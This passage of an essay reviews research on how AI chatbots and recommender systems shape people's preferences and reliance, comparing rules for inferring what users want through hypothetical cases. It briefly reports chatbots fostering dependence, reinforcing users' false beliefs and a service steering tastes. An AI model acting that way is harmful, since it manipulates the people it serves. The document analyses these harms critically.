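The closest thing to such data comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmest version's replies included claims that it had feelings and experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

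At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in loneliness or social connection between users of the warmer and colder versions. This is some evidence that a warm chatbot does not make people lose friends within a month. But friendships can take longer than that to lapse, and everyone in the comparison was using a chatbot.

After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case of this for every 23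 people who used them.

The fox both stopped wanting the grapes and thought less of them. These users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as can happen in addiction. An observer who looked only at how often they came back would conclude that they were enjoying it more and more. Relying only on ratings of first conversations, which developers typically collect, would lead to overestimating how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

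### Fractions without help

Dina's options could also shrink if she forgot how to do things for herself. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked unaided. After about ten minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could answer or skip.

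| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain these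 results.

These experiments are unusually relevant to adaptation because they measure both ability and willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder than it used to. But part of the gap may come from missed practice, since the people without the AI had just done a dozen or so problems by themselves. Participants also lost nothing by skipping problems. The final problems came right after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

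Even a lasting loss of skill may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who have satellite navigation lose little if they can't steer by the stars. The loss becomes serious if the replacement might go away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks of chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, since a company can shut one down. If that happened to Dina's chatbot, she would have neither the chatbot nor her friends.

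### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support too. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

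Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to give up smoking. A chatbot could serve the first desire by handing over the cigarette or the second by withholding it. Anthropic's rule is meant to settle this choice in favour of the second desire, at least if the smoker would stand by it on reflection.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives more weight to user control. When OpenAI announced an early 2025 version, it said that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. If encouraging people to decide for themselves is only a default, a user who has come to prefer being told what to do can switch it off.

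Both documents describe intentions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the intentions in their document. Anthropic published that document a month after the December conversations, so those conversations do not test the published text.

Anthropic's rule works well for Ana, who would say on reflection that she never wanted to confide in friends. It is less reliable for Beth, because if she asks the chatbot whether she has become too dependent, the chatbot may remind her how toxic her friends were. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them. Dina might sincerely say that she doesn't miss anyone.

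A chatbot can influence how someone thinks about her reliance on it without discussing that reliance. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warmer versions moved people's view of their chatbot 14 points out of 100 from "tool" towards "friend", and raised their belief that AI systems are conscious by about 5 points. A person who thinks of the chatbot as a friend will probably find it natural to depend on it, and may feel disloyal if she says she should use it less.

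It would help if someone other than the chatbot asked her the question, both before and after she started using the chatbot. But her earlier answer would also have a weakness, because she would be judging something she had never tried. In the five-minute experiments, the people who asked for a human had underestimated how supportive an AI could be.

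## Rules proposed for what an AI should infer

What a user says before and after she starts relying on a chatbot may both be poor guides to what is good for her, so its developer needs a rule for what to infer. Researchers have proposed several rules, and the cases of three people from earlier sections show where each one goes wrong.

Suppose Jayamma is still carrying bricks, and a job service uses a program to find work for her. She asks only for carrying jobs. A nearby kiln has just started training women as moulders, for twice the pay, but she hasn't heard about it. Ruth asks another program for lifts to choir practice and never mentions the hills or the town hall, which still has no ramp. Karim's television service did drop documentaries. A year later he rates them 2 and quiz shows 8, and he asks for quiz shows.

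Under a good rule, the job service would tell Jayamma about the moulding job. Ruth would get her lifts, and the council would not be told that disabled residents have no interest in its meetings. Karim's service would not treat his new taste as proof that it was right to drop documentaries, and would give him a chance to get them back. These standards are already not neutral, but they are modest, since nobody has to change jobs or watch anything.

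### Present preferences and informed ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind compares six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values, meaning beliefs about what ought to be done. Revealed preferences have practical advantages. An AI can infer these preferences from behaviour it observes and respond without waiting for instructions, and economists have studied the method for decades. The developer also doesn't have to claim to know better than the user.

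Gabriel still rejects revealed preferences as a complete guide because people want things that harm them, want to control how others live, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. He cites Sen on adaptation and warns that an AI that follows adapted preferences may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Jayamma's requests are an example, since kilns that refused to train women helped to produce them.

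The best argument for following present preferences is that an AI might otherwise hold people to old ones. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once and built their own values into the result. Most people would now find those values repressive. Freedman proposes a way to keep an AI up to date with little new data. Developers learn a few basic reward functions from a large set of comparisons and describe each person by the weight she gives each function. A "jury" of these personal models then votes on the AI's possible answers. As values change, developers ask new people a few questions, estimate only their weights, and add them to the jury. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough for one person.

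So far Freedman has tried the method only on simulated people, whose values are meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The method avoids lock-in, but it follows any change, whatever caused it. If Karim's service updated its program every month, the program would quickly and accurately learn to give him quiz shows.

An AI could instead follow the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. This corrects her mistakes without replacing her aims. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate folk theories and change when someone corrects those theories. *Position* (2026) defends the related idea that AI should meet a minimum standard based on what people want from it on reflection, such as accuracy rather than flattery.

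An AI can rely on Jayamma's informed preferences if all she lacks is news of the job, but that may not be enough if she hears the news and says that moulding is men's work. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume's view that a person can have all the facts, reason perfectly about how to get what she wants, and still want anything at all. Karim isn't wrong about anything either, since he remembers documentaries and just no longer enjoys them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences which have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment are no more informed or rational than the ones they replaced, so an AI can't use better information to decide which to follow.

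The idea of full information does not settle whether Karim must have documentaries again for a few months before he counts as fully informed. If he must, the rule has become one about what he would want with different options. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that every proposal for correcting preferences relies on outside judgements, much as Nussbaum objected to Harsanyi's proposal.

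### What people would want with wider options

Under this rule, an AI should infer what a person would prefer if she had enjoyed better options for long enough to get used to them. Khader's definition of adaptive preferences already includes a question of this kind. Carroll and colleagues wanted a similar baseline for recommenders, based on how users' tastes would develop if they could take in everything on the site.

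*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) draws a distinction that supports the rule. One person works long hours because she finds her job fulfilling, and another because she has no real chance to rest, much as one person fasts and another can't afford food. To tell such people apart, an observer has to ask what each would do if she had the choice.

One objection is that this question has no single answer, because having more options changes people in many different ways. With a good school nearby, Jayamma might have become a teacher, a union organiser or a moulder. With better paths, Ruth might have kept her love of the hills or joined the choir anyway.

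Instead of settling on one answer, an AI can consider many plausible histories and look for what they have in common. Suppose a program could work through 100 of them for each person. Jayamma prefers moulding to carrying in 95, Karim prefers documentaries to quiz shows in 60, and Ruth prefers the hills to the choir in 45. The program could then be confident about Jayamma and unsure about Karim, and would have no reason to attribute a hidden love of the hills to Ruth. These figures are invented, and no program can reliably produce such histories today, but people often make rougher estimates of this kind.

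It also helps to consider only the extra options that matter to the decision. The job service needs to predict only whether Jayamma would choose moulding over carrying if both were open to her, not who she would have become with a university degree. Women at kilns that already train women to mould can provide evidence about that choice.

A harder problem is that even a clear answer may no longer suit the person. As Terlazzo's view implies, it would be right to drive Ruth to choir practice even if she had kept her love of the hills in 95 out of 100 histories. The rule is therefore more useful for suggesting what to offer people than for deciding what to give them.

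### Basic interests and capabilities

Another approach is to protect basic interests, whatever people ask for. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these interests than about what it is rational to want. Most accept that health, shelter, education and relationships are good for a person. He treats human interests as a rough boundary that AI should not cross, but adds that they provide no way to settle conflicts between people.

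London and Heidari turn the capability approach into a formal model. Let Q be all the ways of living open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Q* contains the lives in Q that reach an acceptable minimum on each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. M contains the lives in Q that are best by her own considered values. A life belongs to M if no other life in Q does at least as well on all of her goals and better on at least one. London and Heidari say that an AI may affect a person only if it meets two conditions:

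- If Q* contained any lives beforehand, it must still contain at least one afterwards.
- For every life in M, she must still have some option that does at least as well on all her goals.

To be helpful and not merely permissible, an AI has to improve Q* or M. Jayamma's Q* may well be empty, since she earns very little and cannot get skilled work. London and Heidari count information about job openings as a resource, so the job service can help her just by mentioning the moulding job, even though she never asked.

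The model also works fairly well for Ruth. The condition on M protects her lifts to the choir, because a program that replaced them with training on a robotic walking frame would take away a life she ranks among the best. The condition on Q* doesn't require a ramp if she already has an acceptable life without one, but a ramp could still improve her capability to take part in politics. London and Heidari insist that it is always an ethical question whether to help someone by giving her resources, changing her abilities or changing her surroundings. They let the minimum vary with a person's abilities, to avoid demanding the impossible for people with profound disabilities. The risk is that a careless developer might use this to lower Ruth's minimum for political participation when all she needs is a ramp.

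The model doesn't specify whether Karim's earlier or later values count. Suppose documentaries were an important part of how he wanted to live. The condition on M then ruled out dropping them, because by his values at the time he got nothing as good in return. But under the same condition a year later, he lacks nothing, since he now prefers quiz shows. London and Heidari assume that values stay fixed and leave changes in values to later work.

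London and Heidari's conditions do allow the service to bring documentaries back as a free extra. The conditions depend on what Karim is able to do, not on what he then chooses, and adding an option takes nothing away from him. Most of the eight objectives in the comparison of recommenders ruled this out if it would revive a user's old taste.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, addresses the gap more directly. The paper is about an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable thinking. Ruan defines value as a lasting contribution to people's capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and argues that satisfying a want that a system induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. People must also be able to refuse, leave and revise their aims, and no gain in convenience can make up for a loss that takes someone below a basic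 minimum. On this view, Karim's service doesn't get full credit for his 8. But Ruan deliberately gives no equations for the theory, so we can't use it to work out how much credit the service should lose.

### Keeping options open

An AI might avoid these difficulties by not inferring preferences at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) note in *AvE* that an assistant has trouble guessing a person's goal when there are many possibilities. They propose that it instead increase the person's control over her surroundings, so that she can reach whatever goal she has. They tested a version of this with people doing a difficult remote-control task in a simulator, and report that it worked.

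Researchers call this kind of control empowerment, and usually measure it by how much information a person's actions could carry about what happens next. In the simplest case, if a person can reliably bring about any one of n different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ n bits. If Karim can get only quiz shows, he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and adding documentaries gives him log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An assistant that maximised this measure would restore the documentaries whatever his tastes, so adaptation of those tastes can't mislead it.

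*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. The assistant should write the routine, predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has to make a decision. To train it, Ellis and colleagues took code that people had written, used a language model to estimate how probable each continuation was, and kept the longest one whose probability stayed above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the next four lines have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each given the lines before it. The first three lines together have a probability of 0.65, but all four have only 0.19, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

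In a human study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained in a more standard way. The human study was small, but the results suggest that an assistant can be more useful when it makes fewer suggestions.

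This method would handle adapted preferences badly, however, because it treats a predictable choice as one that the assistant can safely make. Ellis and colleagues don't propose it for television, but suppose Karim's service used it after bringing documentaries back. At first he still picks a quiz show 95% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.5, the service would line up 13 quiz shows before letting him choose, because 0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51, just above the cut-off. If he picked quiz shows only 60% of the time, it would let him choose after every programme. Such an assistant would therefore leave the fewest choices to the people who have adapted most completely. An assistant that measured what Karim could do, instead of predicting his choices, would be safer.

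Even then, people sometimes want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that empowering a person may conflict with her goal if pursuing it limits what else she can do. Ruth might promise her choir every weekend for a year, and an assistant that valued open weekends above all would discourage her. The paper also says that developers must be careful about whom they empower. If the job service worked for the owner of the old kiln, it could increase his control by keeping Jayamma available to carry bricks.

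### Reasoning with the person

An AI could also discuss the matter with her. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that learn a user's values and help her live by them. Such an adviser would have one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and would advise her on closing the gap between them. Lang's "anchoring problem" arises when the user's values seem to change. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she states now.

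Suppose a user once told her adviser that she wanted to be a vegetarian, and now says that she doesn't care about eating meat. Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her, her values may really have changed, or she may still hold her old values and be making excuses, perhaps without realising it. Saying she never cared suggests a misunderstanding, and saying she no longer cares suggests a real change, but someone making excuses could say either.

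Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out the inconsistency, asks the person it advises for her reasons, and must explain its own doubts. It can't overrule her, but it can decline to revise its view of her values until she has made a case. She needs a better case if the change is sudden, large and hard to explain. Co-reasoning takes her judgement seriously without simply flattering her, and it uses evidence that only she has.

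An adviser using co-reasoning may still question the wrong people. Ruth's priorities changed a great deal after her accident, so the adviser would ask her to explain them, although she could do so in a sentence. Karim may have lost interest in documentaries so gradually that no single step called for an explanation. If asked, he would truthfully say that he no longer likes them, which would count as a real change of values. Jayamma never said she wanted to be a moulder, so her request for carrying work doesn't contradict anything. Co-reasoning would work better for her and Karim if the adviser also compared what people ask for with what they have been able to get.

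### Norms for the role, and who writes them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow norms suited to its role. A program with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, while a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option in a hard choice. It respects her values, which may matter more than her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating her. It also considers other people.

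They argue that much existing training already works this way. People who compare chatbot answers for a developer are usually judging which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like to receive, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

Norms can apply even when a person is content. A good careers adviser mentions better-paid work to a client who asked only about her current trade, and a decent television service tells its customers what it has withdrawn. But if most people around Jayamma think that moulding is men's work, an adviser who follows local custom won't mention it to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive. They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, rather than let it adopt whatever norms it finds.

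Critics may object that rules based on capabilities or roles leave the decision to developers, who would write the list of capabilities or the job description. Nobody can present such a list as a neutral finding. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum describing her approach as "evaluative and ethical from the start".

The other rules face the same objection, though. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, which histories are plausible, how predictable a choice must be before an assistant makes it, and which changes of mind need explaining. Following present preferences isn't as neutral as it looks, since it let Karim's service decide what he would get used to. With a published list, people can at least see what they are arguing about.

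Developers also don't have to write the list alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a system could harm most, partly because they often know the most about the harm. Some groups might get a veto, so that copyright holders, for instance, could refuse to let a chatbot reproduce their stories even if most users would enjoy it. Ruan would let affected people take part in decisions and challenge them, and would add independent checks. Gabriel argues more generally that the aim should be to find fair principles for people who disagree, rather than to discover the one true morality.

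This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on who gets invited. A company could pick people who are likely to agree with it. Even a fair sample of brick carriers might leave skilled work off the list because no woman they know has done it. It would help to include women who have worked as moulders, much as Begon would consult people who have had a capability before deciding whether it matters.

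### Limits on how far an AI may change people

*Constructive Alignment* combines several of these rules. Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits. It should not set her short-term wants against her long-term values, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or lead her somewhere she would regret. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also not change her preferences too far or too fast. To measure this, they compare her with a baseline:

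change caused at time t = distance between her expected preferences at t with the AI and her expected preferences at t under the baseline

They set one limit on this distance at each moment and another on the total over time.

Suppose we measure Karim's taste as his rating for documentaries minus his rating for quiz shows. It was 7 − 4 = 3 while he had documentaries and 2 − 8 = −6 after he lost them, a change of 9 points. If the limit is 2 points, the service would not have been allowed to drop documentaries. But if the baseline is now continuing with quiz shows, restoring his old taste would also be a change of 9 points, so the limit forbids that too.

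Asking whether Karim would regret the result does not reliably help, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by his preferences at the end, when he may be glad to have quiz shows. They accept that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction, and say that an AI may then need to intervene. Designers can choose another baseline, such as what a good human tutor would do, but they have to defend that choice. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and report no experiments with it.

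### The rules side by side

The table shows the main risk of each rule for the three people, as well as what it gets right.

| Rule | Jayamma | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Finds her carrying work and never mentions moulding | Gets her to the choir, but reports no demand for a ramp | Keeps him on quiz shows and counts this as success |
| Informed preferences | Tells her about the job, but has no answer if she thinks it is for men | Respects the choir, unless the developer assumes that an informed person would prefer to walk | Keeps him on quiz shows, since he has made no mistake |
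| Wider options | Recognises that she would probably choose moulding | May favour the hills over the life she has now | Suggests documentaries, with some doubt |
| Basic capabilities | Tells her about the job | Supports a ramp, but may set her minimum too low | Has little to say, because documentaries are not a basic need |
| Open options | Adds moulding, unless it serves the kiln's owner | Supports a ramp, but may discourage commitments | Restores documentaries, but may choose for him if he is predictable |
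| Reasoning together | Sees nothing to discuss | Makes her justify a change she understands well | Accepts a gradual change as his own |
| Role norms | Tells her about the job, unless local custom forbids it | Respects the choir, but needs a norm about access | Tells him what the service dropped, if the norms require it |

The rules that start from what people ask for do badly with Jayamma and Karim, whose requests reflect what they have been able to get. The wider-options rule does better with them but may lead an AI to overrule Ruth. For all three people, the results of the rules based on capabilities, open options and roles depend heavily on how somebody fills in the details.

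### Inferring a preference and acting on it

A program can be right about what someone prefers and still treat them badly. Karim really does prefer quiz shows now. His service makes a mistake only if it concludes that it never needs to mention documentaries again. It could instead record that he prefers quiz shows, that it withdrew documentaries before his taste changed, and that nobody knows what he would choose if he had them back.

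How sure a program needs to be depends on what it is going to do. Suppose the moulding job would be worth 100 points to Jayamma if she turned out to want it, and that she would lose 1 point in wasted time by hearing about it if she didn't. If p is the probability that she would want the job, telling her is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. Now suppose the service could move her to the new kiln without asking, and that she would lose 300 points if she didn't want to go. Moving her is better than doing nothing only when 100p is greater than 300(1 − p), or when p is above 75%. A program that put the probability at 30% should therefore tell her about the job but not move her.

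Even at 95%, the service should tell her and let her decide. London and Heidari allow overriding a competent adult only under strict conditions. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform and one absent-mindedly steps onto the wrong train. The other may pull her off because he knows where she wants to go, she is unaware of her mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm does little harm. The job service has time to explain. Most assistants can send a message, so lack of time will seldom justify overriding anyone.

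Offers can go wrong too. Jayamma may not trust an advertisement from a kiln that has never employed a woman as a moulder, so the service might put her in touch with one of the first trainees. Ruth would reasonably be annoyed if a program suggested the hills every week. It could ask once, and again only if something changed, such as a new path she could use in her wheelchair.

The same care applies when a program reports people's choices to others. Ruth's program could report to the council both that no wheelchair users asked for lifts to the town hall last year and that the building has steps and no ramp.
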